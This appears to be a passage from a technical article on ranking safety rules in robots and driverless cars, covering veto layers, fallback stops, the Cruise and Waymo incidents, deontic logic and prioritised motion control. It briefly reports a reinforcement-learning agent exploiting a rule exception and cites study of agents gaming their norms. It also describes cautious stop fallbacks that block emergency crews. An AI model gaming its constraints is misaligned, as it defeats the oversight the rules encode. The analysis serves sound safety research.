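The protective stop follows the same logic as Simplex. If a robot arm takes 0.5 seconds to stop, a person walking towards it at 1.6 m/s covers 0.8 m in that time, so the arm has to start stopping while she is still more than 0.8 m from its reach. Part 2 of the standard, also from ISO (2025), covers this method, called "speed and separation monitoring", and has a mandatory annex on the separation distance. IBF Solutions reports that the European Union listed both parts as harmonised standards in September 2026, so machine builders who follow them can presume that they meet the corresponding legal requirements.

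ISO limits Part 1 of the standard to workplaces without public access and excludes consumer products and service robots that the public can reach. It also excludes hazards from the movement of a mobile platform that carries a robot. A fixed arm behind a light curtain can nearly always stop safely, because it stands on a firm base and nobody depends on it to move. Neither condition holds for the robot that carries tea through a hall, or for a driverless car.

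### Rescues that nobody proposes, and rules that forbid everything

A layer that can only veto actions cannot start a rescue that the planner hasn't proposed. In the example of the person walking towards a hole, the robot can intercept her by moving "ahead right". Suppose the planner proposes only "ahead left" and "stand still", which both let her fall in. If the layer's rule covers only harm that the robot causes directly, both actions pass. If the rule also covers harm through inaction, the layer rejects both and the robot stops by default, which is the same as "stand still". Bremner and colleagues gave their ethical layer its own planner for this reason. Arkin's group also went beyond blocking, at least in name. Arkin told Robohub that the group was using an "intervening" ethical governor in health care.

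A veto layer can also reject every action, leaving *P* empty. Suppose a driverless car is waiting at a red light with an ambulance behind it. Its rules forbid it from entering a junction on red, driving on the pavement or blocking an emergency vehicle.

| Action | Enters on red | Drives on the pavement | Blocks the ambulance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in place | No | No | Yes |
| Pull forward into the junction | Yes | No | No |
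| Pull over onto the pavement | No | Yes | No |

Each action breaks a rule, so the layer has nothing to pass on. If the fallback is to stop, the car stays in place, even though the layer has just rejected that action. With this fallback, blocking an ambulance is in effect ranked as the least serious of the three breaches, though the designer may never have decided that it is.

More rules make the problem more frequent, because each extra rule either shrinks *P* or leaves it unchanged. A designer who adds rules out of caution therefore makes the robot use its fallback more often, so the fallback should be designed with at least as much care as the rules. *Physical AI Safety* (Gill-Lakhowal, 2026) similarly argues that engineers in factories should define approved exit states before a robot loses its authorisation to act. Another solution is minimum-violation planning, which ranks the rules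 and lets the robot break the least important one.

### Stopping is also an action

A fallback has consequences even when it consists of doing nothing. Engineers distinguish three kinds of stop, which Universal Robots' *Glossary* defines by what happens to the power:

- Category 0 cuts the power at once. Each joint brakes as fast as it can, so the arm may leave its programmed path.
- Category 1 brings the robot to a halt under control and then cuts the power.
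- Category 2 brings it to a halt under control and leaves the power on.

A fixed arm is safe after any of these stops. But a humanoid robot needs its motors to stay upright, so a category 0 or 1 stop can make it fall. Some humanoids weigh nearly 200 pounds (about 90 kg). In Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans*, a functional safety engineer warns that a humanoid without power "can fall over and crush you". Makers told the newspaper they knew of no one seriously hurt or killed by a humanoid, although few of these robots work beside people yet.

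ISO's committee draft *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* covers robots that need active control to keep their balance and could become unstable without power. It applies only to workplaces that restrict public access. According to Mint, ISO's expert panel expects to publish a standard by mid-2028. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that safety standards lag behind the technology.

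Manufacturers are also inventing their own fallbacks. Neura Robotics says that if its 176-pound humanoid detects a fault such as an unresponsive knee, the robot first tries to recover its balance. If it can't, it collapses onto itself, which should keep it from toppling onto someone nearby. These fallbacks are ranked, and the last is meant to limit the harm from a fall the robot can't prevent.

A car stays upright without power, but it can still block a road. On 1 March 2026, a Waymo robotaxi stopped across a road in Austin, Texas, and temporarily blocked emergency crews on their way to a mass shooting until a police officer moved it, according to Land Line's *Driverless taxi keeps emergency responders from Austin shooting* (2026). The article does not attribute any of the deaths to the delay. It also gives no cause for the stop, so the car may have stopped as a fallback or failed to complete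 a turn.

Other cases are less dramatic. Blasting News' *Waymo* (2026) reports that police or firefighters had to move stuck Waymo cars during emergencies at least six times. In August 2025, one car could not get past traffic that had slowed for a fire on a Californian motorway, even with help from Waymo's remote staff. A highway patrol officer drove it to a car park about half an hour after the call. San Francisco's head of emergency management complained that the city's crews were becoming Waymo's default roadside assistance. In September 2026, an empty Waymo held up a fire engine trying to turn into a hotel driveway, according to AutoSpies' *Austin Waymo Forces Stand Off With Fire Truck* (2026).

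In July 2026 the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), sent a public letter to developers of driverless cars. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers* describes a "clear pattern" of these cars interfering with emergency crews. Some had blocked ambulances and firefighters, but others had driven into emergency scenes, so excessive caution doesn't explain every case. In the letter, NHTSA rejects the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases". Companies had until the end of the month to explain how they would fix the problem, according to Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026). Texas has gone further, with new rules that require operators to have an emergency response plan, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026).

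Waymo defends its cars by citing data in which they are much less likely than human drivers to cause crashes with serious injuries (Maxwell, 2026, *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones*). That may well be true, but it doesn't address the complaint about blocked roads. A car that stops whenever it is unsure should crash less often but block more roads, and crash data leave out harm to a patient waiting for the ambulance. The car's safety rule leaves out the same harm if it covers only the people near the car.

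### The Cruise collision

A stopped car blocks the road, so designers have given driverless cars another fallback: pulling over before they stop. Engineers call the resulting state a minimal risk condition. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that the term means only a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash, not necessarily the state with the least risk.

The difference mattered in San Francisco on the evening of 2 October 2023. A robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was waiting at a red light beside a Nissan with a human driver. After the light turned green, a pedestrian began to cross on the far side of the junction, against her signal. Koopman combined the timelines from two reports that Cruise later commissioned, one from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one from the engineering consultancy Exponent.

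| Time from the robotaxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 s | The pedestrian enters the crossing. The robotaxi predicts that she will clear its lane, and keeps accelerating |
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph, in view of the robotaxi's camera |
| −0.78 s | She enters the robotaxi's lane about 21.5 feet ahead. Braking at this moment would have avoided contact |
| −0.25 s | The robotaxi sends commands to brake and steer |
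| 0 s | It hits her at 18.6 mph and classifies the collision as a side impact |
| 1.78 s | It comes to a stop with her underneath |
| 1.83 s | It starts to pull over |
| 5.8 s | Wheel slip puts it into a degraded mode, and it begins to slow down |
| 8.8 s | It comes to rest |

The robotaxi tracked the woman correctly at first. It stopped tracking her about a second after the Nissan hit her, and recognised her only intermittently after that. It braked because something was in the road ahead, but did not register that a pedestrian was about to go under its wheels. During the impact, the robotaxi's own body partly hid her from its laser sensors.

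The robotaxi's fallback then depended on how it had classified the collision. IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership* says Exponent found that the robotaxi would have made an emergency stop if it had not mistaken the collision for a side impact. Clearing the road is a reasonable response to a side impact. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* adds that an error about the car's location contributed. The car was already in the lane next to the kerb.

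The woman had already been struck by two cars and run over when the Cruise car began to pull over. It dragged her about 20 feet (6 m) at up to 7.7 mph, which Fortune (2024) reports caused severe injuries. If the car had made an emergency stop instead, she would still have been trapped under it, but not dragged. Cruise's remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already moving by then. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. Cruise acknowledged that this was partly because it had failed to tell officials about the dragging.

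Quinn Emanuel's report stresses that none of this would have happened if the Nissan had not hit the pedestrian first. Koopman accepts that this is narrowly true but replies that a robotaxi must expect trouble that other people cause. His reply is convincing, since a fallback exists for such situations. He argues that the car should at least have needed its remote staff's permission to move again. Exponent itself concluded that an attentive human driver would have known there had been an impact and investigated before driving on.

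Exponent found no faulty hardware or software, so the car appears to have followed its design. Its designers had in effect ranked clearing the road above staying put after a side impact, and this ranking depended on the car classifying the collision correctly.

### The case for a small, separate layer

Vetoes can still be a good idea, mainly because engineers can test them thoroughly. A layer whose rules depend on ten yes-or-no facts has 1,024 possible inputs, and a computer can try them all in moments. By comparison, the check that Bremner and colleagues ran on three tasks took days.

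The layer is also independent of the planner. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) presents this as the reason to use Simplex, because it allows a system to run advanced controllers that nobody has certified. A manufacturer can replace the planner without invalidating the proof about the backup, as long as the robot's body and brakes stay the same. This independence matters more as planners come to depend on machine learning, which is difficult to verify directly. When a veto layer blocks an action, it can also report which rule was responsible, as the ethical governor does.

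The layer is only partly independent of the planner if both rely on the same perception. Cruise's car chose the wrong fallback because it had misjudged the collision, and even a perfectly verified rule would have led to the same choice if it relied on the same misjudgement. A light curtain avoids this weakness because it stops a robot arm without using the arm's own model of the scene. A similarly crude mechanism finally brought the robotaxi to a stop when it detected that a wheel was slipping, without recognising that a person was underneath. Without that mechanism, the car might have dragged her for up to 100 feet, according to Quinn Emanuel's report.

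## Logics of obligation, exception and priority

The driverless car at the red light could not obey all three of its rules, and a veto layer can report only that every action breaks a rule. Deontic logic, the logic of what is obligatory, permitted and forbidden, lets a robot derive what it ought to do from its rules and the facts, even when no rule mentions the case explicitly. *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving* (Neufeld, 2024) gives a small example. One rule forbids violating patient privacy, and a definition states that accessing file X counts as violating patient privacy. Together they forbid accessing the file, though neither does so alone. A program that looked only for an action called "violate privacy" would miss the breach.

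Robots need many such definitions, because rules use words like "harm" and "privacy" while controllers work with positions and speeds.

### Two obligations that clash

Standard deontic logic has one basic operator, O, where O(*p*) means that *p* is obligatory. The other two notions follow from it:

- *p* is forbidden if O(not *p*);
- *p* is permitted if it is not the case that O(not *p*).

If two things are each obligatory, doing both is obligatory. Whatever follows logically from something obligatory is obligatory too. *Automated Reasoning for Robot Ethics* (2015) shows how a theorem prover, a program that searches for proofs, can use this logic to prove properties of ethical codes.

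The logic breaks down when obligations clash. Suppose the car must enter the junction to let the ambulance through, and must not enter it because the light is red:

1. O(enter).
2. O(not enter).
3. O(enter and not enter), because obligations combine.
4. O(drive on the pavement), because a contradiction implies every statement.

Line 4 works for any other action too, so two sensible traffic rules oblige the car to do everything. Standard deontic logic also assumes that nothing is both obligatory and forbidden, which makes lines 1 and 2 inconsistent on their own. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, call the result "normative explosion". They note that logicians can block it only by weakening principles that had seemed self-evident, such as "ought implies can".

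### Do not hit anyone, but if you will, hit them slowly

A contrary-to-duty obligation applies only when the robot violates another obligation. For example, a delivery robot might have two rules: do not hit anyone, and if you are going to hit someone, do it slowly. The robot comes round a corner and finds a person too close to avoid. It will hit her at 1 km/h if it brakes and at 6 km/h if it doesn't.

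The hard constraint "hit nobody" rejects both actions. A second constraint, "any hit must be slow", doesn't help. The robot may take only actions that meet both constraints, and an action that hits nobody meets the second one automatically. In symbols,

(not hit) and (if hit, then slow) is equivalent to (not hit).

The second constraint therefore never changes which actions are permitted. If the designer keeps only the second constraint, the robot is allowed to brake, but it is also allowed to nudge people gently out of its way on an ordinary day.

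Standard deontic logic has trouble with the same pair of rules. Given that the robot will hit someone, it ought to hit her slowly. Hitting her slowly implies hitting her, so it ought to hit her, which contradicts the rule that it ought not to. Philosophers call this Forrester's paradox. In the version that Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022) retell in *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*, Smith ought not to murder Jones, but if he does, he ought to murder him gently.

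A robot that picks the action with the lowest harm score would also brake, without using any formal logic. But the second duty is often of a different kind from the first. A robot that has hit someone should stay where it is and call for help, and a harm score for the collision doesn't include that duty.

### Rules that hold unless something beats them

Defeasible deontic logic avoids the explosion by letting one rule beat another. It has three kinds of rule:

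- A strict rule has no exceptions.
- A defeasible rule holds unless a conflicting rule beats it.
- A defeater can block another rule's conclusion but establishes no obligation of its own, so designers use it for permissions.

A superiority relation states which rule wins when two conflict. Suppose the car's designers write three defeasible rules:

- R1: if the light is red, do not enter the junction.
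- R2: if an ambulance is waiting behind, enter the junction.
- R3: if someone is on the crossing, do not enter the junction.

They also specify that R2 beats R1 and that R3 beats R2. To prove that an action is obligatory, the program needs a rule in favour whose conditions hold. It then checks that every rule against the action either does not apply or loses to an applicable rule in favour.

With a red light, an ambulance and an empty crossing, R2 supports entering. R2 overrides R1, which opposes entering, and R3 doesn't apply, so the car must enter. If a pedestrian then steps onto the crossing, R3 opposes entering and no rule overrides it, so the proof that the car must enter fails. R1 and R3 now both support staying out, and R3 overrides R2, the only rule against it, so the car must stay where it is.

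One new fact has reversed the conclusion. This cannot happen in ordinary logic, where a proof remains valid however many facts are added. The designers could also turn R2 into a defeater, which would cancel the ban in R1 when the crossing is empty but would not require the car to enter. The car could then enter or wait, whichever suited its journey. If they made R1 strict instead, the car would have to wait at every red light, with or without an ambulance.

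### A supervisor for a learning agent

In 2021, Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, in *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, added this logic to an agent trained by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error with rewards. The agent played the arcade game Pac-Man, eating pellets in a maze while avoiding two ghosts. After eating a "power pellet", Pac-Man can also eat the ghosts for extra points. The team added a rule that forbade eating the ghosts.

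Before each move, the supervisor turns the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts into facts. If an edible ghost is within reach to the north, moving north counts as eating it, so the theorem prover concludes that moving north is forbidden. The supervisor removes the forbidden moves, and the agent chooses the best remaining one.

The 2022 study tested several sets of rules over 1,000 games each:

| Rules | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
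|---|---|---|---|
| No supervisor | 90.9% | 1,608 | 1.74 |
| Eat no ghosts | 90.7% | 1,210 | 0.043 |
| Eat no ghosts, and avoid the power pellets | 13.9% | 28 | 0 |
| Eat no ghosts, and avoid whole areas around the power pellets | 0% | −175 | 0 |
| Eat no ghosts, but after one breach eat as many as you like | 91.4% | 1,232 | 0.097 |

The basic rule worked well. The agent lost the points for eating ghosts but won almost as often. The third row shows what can happen when a supervisor restricts an agent that never learned the rules. The agent could still have won without the power pellets, but when the supervisor removed its preferred move, its next choice was sometimes to stand still, and Pac-Man could stay stuck until a ghost caught it. In the fourth row, the agent needed the food in the closed areas to win.

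With the exception in the last row, the agent broke the rule 55 times but ate 97 ghosts, because the first breach made the others legal. Neufeld and colleagues attribute the extra breaches to the agent learning that permitted ghosts brought rewards, so that it got into more situations where it couldn't avoid eating one. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, studies a related problem, norm avoidance, in which an agent learns to game its norms. A designer who writes an exception should therefore check whether the robot can bring about the exception's conditions itself.

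In the basic version, Pac-Man broke the rule only when it had no legal move, usually because it was in a passage between two edible ghosts. In that situation, the supervisor scores each move by subtracting the number of rules it breaks from the number it follows, and recommends the move with the highest score. This scoring handles contrary-to-duty obligations. The team added the rule "if Pac-Man eats a ghost, it must do so while standing still" and re-examined one recorded position in which every move broke a rule. Moving east or west now broke two rules and stopping broke one, so the supervisor recommended stopping. The same scoring would make the delivery robot brake.

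Counting broken rules gives every rule the same weight, so breaking one rule against killing scores better than breaking two rules about noise. It also wouldn't help in the original red-light example, where each of the car's three actions breaks exactly one rule.

Later versions moved the rules into training. Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, used the supervisor to decide when to punish the agent as it learned. An agent trained this way can learn to avoid situations where it has no legal move. But this version could not handle contrary-to-duty obligations or rank breaches by seriousness. Neufeld addressed both problems in 2024 by counting violations during training. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, trained agents to minimise penalties for violations, and report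 that this also covers exceptions and duties with a time limit. Clashes between rules remain difficult, and *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) sets them aside for now.

### One situation, several principles

HERA (hybrid ethical reasoning agent), a software library by Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, applies logic to whole ethical principles instead of single rules. According to *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (2018), a user first describes a situation by listing the possible actions, the background facts, the consequences and what causes what. Each ethical principle is a set of logical formulas, and HERA checks whether an action satisfies them. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020), a survey, lists consequentialist calculations and the doctrine of double effect among the principles HERA uses.

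The smart home that would not evacuate used Juno, a re-implementation of HERA. The case shows how much the choice of principle matters. The home could turn on the lights, attempt an evacuation, do both or do neither. Doing both had a total value of 9 and the other options had totals of 0 or less, so the home would have done both under a principle that compared totals.

The doctrine of double effect ruled this out because the lights were a bad means to a good end. Dennis and Fisher explain that the program identifies a means by changing one fact and recalculating. With the lights off, nobody would have reached safety, so the lights counted as a means. HERA makes such disagreements between principles easy to find, but somebody still has to decide which principle the robot follows. Nallur is also concerned that people must build the causal model in advance and the robot cannot revise it when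 circumstances change.

Dennis, Fisher, Slavkovik and Webster (2016) ranked the principles themselves in their work on the uncrewed aircraft. As Dennis and Fisher restate the definitions, an ethical principle E*φ* means that the agent considers it unethical to cause or allow *φ* to be false. An ethical policy is a finite set of principles ranked by how bad it is to violate them, with ties allowed. What counts as a violation depends on the context. Landing on a road, for instance, endangers people only if somebody is using it, so the preferred landing site can change while the ranking stays the same.

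### The blood-delivery robot

*Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (Grandi, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) ranks values and goals together and applies the ranking to whole plans. In its example, a person is blocking the way of a hospital robot delivering blood. The robot can wait after asking her to move, which delays it, or sound a loud air horn, which annoys people and is dangerous near an operating theatre. Its values are, in order, never to do anything dangerous and never to annoy anyone. Its goals are to arrive and to arrive without delay.

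| Plan | Never dangerous | Never annoying | Arrives | Arrives without delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask, then move | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Horn, then move, far from the theatre | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Horn, then move, near the theatre | No | No | Yes | Yes |

A setting called the morality level determines where the goals rank relative to the values. At level 3 the goals come last. Far from the theatre, both plans are safe, so the robot chooses by the second value, not annoying people, and asks. At level 2, which could represent an urgent delivery to an operation in progress, the goals rank above the second value. The horn achieves both goals and asking achieves only one, so the robot sounds the horn. Near the theatre it asks at either level, because the horn violates the first value. At level 1 the goals would come first and the robot would use the horn even near the theatre, so Grandi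 and colleagues would restrict this robot to levels 2 and 3.

When the ranking places one plan above another, the robot can easily explain its choice by naming the value or set of values that decided it. But a plan either satisfies a value or doesn't, so the model treats a short beep and a minute of noise as equally annoying. The example also assumes that asking always works. If the person stayed near the theatre, the robot would have to weigh the danger of the horn against the danger to a patient who needs blood, but the model treats a late blood delivery only as a missed goal. Grandi and colleagues had not yet tried the method on a robot.

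### Who decides which rule wins

The logic doesn't supply the superiority relation it applies. In most of these systems, the designers write it along with the rules. Fifty rules form 1,225 pairs, and although most never conflict, someone has to find those that do. The Pac-Man studies are only weak evidence that this is manageable, because the original game had one rule, so there was nothing to rank.

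Alcaraz uses a system called Jiminy to decide between the views of several stakeholders, such as the user, the manufacturer and the law. Jiminy first checks whether their arguments already settle the matter, because one party's reason may defeat another's. If not, it combines their rules and tries again. It uses context-sensitive rules about whose view takes precedence only if both steps fail. People therefore have fewer priorities to set, but somebody must still write the precedence rules.

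If the designers forget to rank two conflicting rules, the logic stays consistent but gives no guidance. Suppose they never specified that R2 beats R1. With a red light, an ambulance and an empty crossing, each rule blocks the other, and the program can prove neither that the car must enter nor that it must not. The supervisor permits any action it cannot prove forbidden, so the car would do whatever suited its journey, as if neither rule existed. A safer design would report the clash or use a fallback that the designers had chosen for it.

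A circular ranking is worse, because if R1 beat R2 and R2 also beat R1, the program could prove both that the car must enter and that it must not. Consistency is therefore guaranteed only if the superiority relation has no circles, which a program can check before the robot is switched on.

Designers must also decide whether a more specific rule should beat a higher-ranked one. Neufeld uses the textbook case in which birds normally fly but penguins do not, where the narrower rule should clearly win. The narrower rule also seems right for a care robot that must not touch residents without their consent, but should check the breathing of one who has collapsed. But a rule such as "if a delivery is late and someone is in the way, sound the horn" is also more specific than "never do anything dangerous", and here the broader rule should win. Specificity is a good guide only when the designers wrote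 the narrow rule as an exception to the broad one, rather than when the two merely conflict. Defeasible deontic logic allows either rule in a pair to win, so designers should record which exceptions to a safety rule they intend.

### Paying to break a rule

Kasenberg and Scheutz resolve conflicts with numerical penalties instead of a superiority relation. Their simulated vacuum-cleaning robot can suspend any rule for one time step, but it then incurs a penalty equal to the rule's weight. The weights are 1 for keeping the rooms clean, 5 for not interrupting people, 200 for avoiding damage to itself and 40,000 for preventing injury to humans. The robot looks for the course of action with the lowest expected total penalty. Penalties count 1% less with each time step, so breaking a rule of weight 1 forever gives a total of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100.

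| Situation | Cost of leaving the mess | Cost of vacuuming it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A puddle that would damage the robot but dries in three steps | 1 + 0.99 + 0.98 = 2.97 | 200 | Wait |
| Broken glass, with a 12.5% chance per step that a person walks in | At least 1 + 40,000 × 0.125 = 5,001 | 200 | Vacuum |
| Broken glass, and the robot can warn a person who may be on the phone | 5 × 0.8 × 0.99 + 100 = 103.96 | 200 | Warn her and leave the glass |

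This method accounts for how long a breach lasts, which the Pac-Man supervisor doesn't. The rule "always keep the rooms clean" is impossible to obey, because the person keeps making messes and the robot's battery runs down. The robot calculates that it should occasionally suspend the rule to recharge, since a flat battery would mean breaking the rule permanently.

But the costs are a weighted sum, so the weights don't guarantee a ranking. A single 0.4% risk of injuring someone costs 160, less than the 200 for damage to the robot. With a smaller discount, where each step counted only 0.1% less than the one before, leaving the glass for ever would cost 1,000 instead of 100, and in the third situation the robot would damage itself to clean the floor. Kasenberg and Scheutz use the discount to keep the totals finite and accept that discounting future wrongs is open to debate.

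### How long the reasoning takes

Applying the rules to the current situation takes little computing time. In the Pac-Man tests, the theorem prover took 1.1 milliseconds on average on a laptop, with rarely more than 50 rules, and its running time grows linearly with the size of the rule set. When every move broke a rule, finding the least bad one took 45.6 milliseconds on average and 114 at most. A robot moving at 2 m/s would travel about 23 cm in 114 milliseconds, and these slower decisions come when it has the least margin for delay.

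Planning ahead takes much more computation. Grandi and colleagues prove that comparing two finished plans is fast, but that deciding whether any plan satisfies all the values is PSPACE-complete. The running time of every known method for such problems can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. The computation in Kasenberg and Scheutz's method grows exponentially with the number of rules, and their tests used at most four rules and two rooms. They also assumed that the robot knew the probability of every outcome, which they admit is rare in practice.

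## Ranked constraints in the motion controller

The Pac-Man supervisor took up to 114 milliseconds to find the least bad move, but a robot arm may need a new command every millisecond, which leaves no time to search for proofs. Designers therefore build the ranking into the calculation that converts a desired motion into joint speeds or torques, the turning forces that motors apply.

### Motions that leave the first task undisturbed

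The oldest method relies on spare joints. Six numbers describe the position and orientation of a robot's hand, so an arm with seven joints can keep its hand still while its elbow moves. The joint motions that keep the hand still make up the null space of the hand's task. Null-space control moves the joints as the first task requires and limits the second task to motions in the first task's null space. *Hierarchical Task Model Predictive Control for Sequential Mobile Manipulation Tasks* (Du, Zhou and Schoellig, 2026) traces the method to 1981 and its extension to any number of tasks to 1991.

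For two tasks, the standard formula is

*q̇* = *J*₁⁺*ẋ*₁ + (*J*₂*N*₁)⁺(*ẋ*₂ − *J*₂*J*₁⁺*ẋ*₁), where *N*₁ = *I* − *J*₁⁺*J*₁.

- *q̇* is the list of joint speeds that the controller sends to the motors.
- *ẋ*₁ and *ẋ*₂ are the speeds that the two tasks require, for example of the hand and of the base.
- *J*₁ and *J*₂ are Jacobians, tables of numbers that convert joint speeds into task speeds for the robot's current posture.
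- The sign ⁺ marks a pseudo-inverse, which converts a task speed back into the smallest joint speeds that produce it.
- *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves any list of speeds unchanged.
- *N*₁ is the null-space projector, which removes from a joint motion whatever would disturb task 1.

The last bracket is the speed that task 2 still needs once task 1 has its motion.

Suppose the household robot is holding out a cup of tea when it has to start moving towards its next job. Its base drives along a line, and its arm slides in and out along the same line, so the hand's velocity is the sum of their velocities. Task 1 is to keep the hand still, and task 2 is to move the base forward at 0.2 m/s. Here *J*₁ is (1 1) and *J*₂ is (1 0), and the formula gives a velocity of 0.2 m/s forward for the base and 0.2 m/s backward for the arm, which keeps the cup still. A third task that required a fixed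 arm length would have no effect, because the first two already determine how both joints move.

### Trouble near a straight arm

In a singular posture, there is some direction in which the hand cannot move, however the joints turn. A straight arm is the usual example, because bending the elbow slightly barely changes the arm's reach. If an arm with two 0.5 m links has to pull its hand straight in at 0.1 m/s, the elbow must turn at 0.1 / (0.5 × sin(*b*/2)) radians per second, where *b* is the angle by which the elbow departs from straight. The required speed rises from 0.4 radians per second (23° per second) at a bend of 60° to 11.5 radians per second (almost two full turns per second) at a bend of 2°.

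Motors cannot follow such commands, and when they fall short, the robot performs the first task less accurately too. The same thing can happen when each task is easy by itself but the second needs almost exactly the motion that the first rules out. *J*₂*N*₁ is then close to zero and its pseudo-inverse is huge, so a low-ranked task can require very fast joint movements. In theory these don't disturb the hand, but they do once the motors reach their limits. The usual remedy is to penalise high joint speeds, which keeps the motion smooth, but the robot then no longer follows the first task exactly.

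Null-space control also cannot handle inequality constraints (*Constrained Motion Planning for a Robotic Endoscope Holder*, 2024), a weakness that matters more for safety because most safety rules are inequalities. The formula can keep a robot exactly 2 m from a person, but it cannot express a rule to stay at least 2 m away. A robot that treated this rule as an equality would move toward people whenever they were more than 2 m away. *NIPM-HLSP* (2021) describes how later methods solved this by giving each inequality a slack variable, which allows inequalities at any rank.

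### One rank at a time

These methods lead to hierarchical quadratic programming. A quadratic program finds the values that minimise a sum of squares within linear limits, and computers can solve small ones very quickly. If *u* is the command to the motors, the designer writes the constraints of rank *k* as *A*ₖ*u* ≤ *b*ₖ, and the controller proceeds as follows:

1. Start with every command that meets the hard constraints, such as the motors' limits.
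2. For rank 1, find the smallest slack *s*₁, measured by its sum of squares, for which some command satisfies *A*₁*u* ≤ *b*₁ + *s*₁.
3. Fix *s*₁ at that value and discard every command that would need more.
4. Do the same for rank 2 with the remaining commands, and continue down the list.

This is a lexicographic ordering with squared slack in place of harm. Each step can only discard commands, so a lower rank cannot undo what a higher rank achieved. In keyhole surgery, for example, an instrument must pivot at the incision so that it doesn't tear the patient's skin. *Manipulability maximization in constrained inverse kinematics of surgical robots* (2024) enforces this rule strictly and uses weights only between tasks of equal rank.

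Du and colleagues tested a ranked controller on a UR10 arm mounted on a wheeled base, a robot with nine independent movements. The first priority was to keep the hand in place, and the second was to move the base along a path. Their controller uses model predictive control, so it plans a short stretch of motion, here one second, and replans at every cycle. It solves the tracking tasks in order of priority over the full second.

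In 25 tests, the base had to drive towards a point out of the arm's reach and then return. It drove outwards only until the arm was straight, so the hand's task kept its priority over the base's. On the way back, the base's tracking error was 42% lower on average with the new controller than with an older ranked controller that considered only the present moment. Part of this gap comes from tuning, because the team had matched the controllers on the outward trip and the older one needed different settings for the return. Both controllers did worse when the arm had to work near its singular posture. The new controller took 63 ms to compute each solution, compared with 17 ms for the older one, so it ran at 10 commands per second instead of 50.

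In a second experiment, the robot made deliveries to three people. It finished 2.3 times faster than with a controller that did one task at a time, because the base could start moving toward the next person while the hand was still serving the previous one.

The ranking was less strict in practice than in the mathematics. In a simulated test, Du and colleagues allowed the base's task to worsen the hand's planned position by up to 1 mm. The hand's error averaged about 3 mm, because the limit applied only to the predicted motion. For the real robot, they turned the collision constraints into penalties, since sensor noise could otherwise have left the optimization problem without a solution.

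### Two people and a 3 m gap

Suppose a robot is directly between two people, Anna and Ben, who are 3 m apart, and it must keep 2 m from each. If it stands *x* metres from Anna, it is 3 − *x* metres from Ben, so it is 2 − *x* metres too close to Anna and *x* − 1 metres too close to Ben. For any *x* between 1 and 2, these shortfalls add up to 1 m.

If the constraints have equal rank, the controller minimises (2 − *x*)² + (*x* − 1)², which is smallest at *x* = 1.5. If Anna's constraint ranks first, it needs no slack as long as *x* is at least 2. The controller then applies the second-ranked constraint and chooses *x* = 2, the permitted position furthest from Ben.

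| Rule | Distance from Anna | Distance from Ben | Anna's shortfall | Ben's shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rank | 1.5 m | 1.5 m | 0.5 m | 0.5 m |
| Equal rank, Anna's square weighted 9 | 1.9 m | 1.1 m | 0.1 m | 0.9 m |
| Anna first | 2 m | 1 m | 0 | 1 m |
| Ben first | 1 m | 2 m | 1 m | 0 |

The even split depends on squaring the shortfalls, which makes one shortfall of 1 m count twice as much as two of 0.5 m combined. Without squaring, every position from 1 m to 2 m would tie, and any weight above 1 would give Anna her full 2 m.

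Equal rank is better here because nothing about Anna justifies moving the robot closer to Ben. If Ben were a filing cabinet, ranking Anna first would be right. A designer who gives each constraint its own rank for convenience may rank people without meaning to.

*Prioritized Constraints in Optimization-Based Control* (Arnström and Garofalo, 2025) allows both arrangements. It defines the prioritised intersection of two sets as the points of the first set that violate the second least. This is the ordinary intersection when the sets overlap, and it still contains at least one point when they don't, provided the first set isn't empty. The method therefore avoids the veto layer's problem of having nothing to pass on, unless the hard constraints conflict with each other.

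Solving one program per rank takes time, so Arnström and Garofalo also wrote a faster solver. They tested it on random problems with ten ranks, 50 unknowns and up to 20 constraints per rank, using 1,000 problems for each mix of equalities and inequalities. It was faster than two existing solvers, and the difference was largest when most constraints were inequalities.

They then used it to steer a simulated car past three obstacles, not all of which it could avoid. The controller planned 0.3 seconds ahead and handled six ranks within its 10 ms cycle, which they say the older solvers could not have done. When they changed the ranking of the obstacles, the car took a different course and violated the constraints for the lower-ranked ones.

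The paper's opening example ranks avoiding collisions above staying on the road, but its simulation reverses that order. The mechanical steering limit comes first, followed by tyre grip, the edge of the road and the obstacles. The simulated car would therefore hit an obstacle rather than leave the road, which is sensible if the obstacle is a cardboard box but not if it is a pedestrian. The solver enforces the constraints equally well whether the road or the obstacles rank higher.

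### The smallest change that keeps the margin

A minimum distance does not tell a controller how fast it may approach. A control barrier function turns a safety margin into a limit on speed. The margin *h* is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the edge of the unsafe region, and the rule is

*ḣ* ≥ −*αh*,

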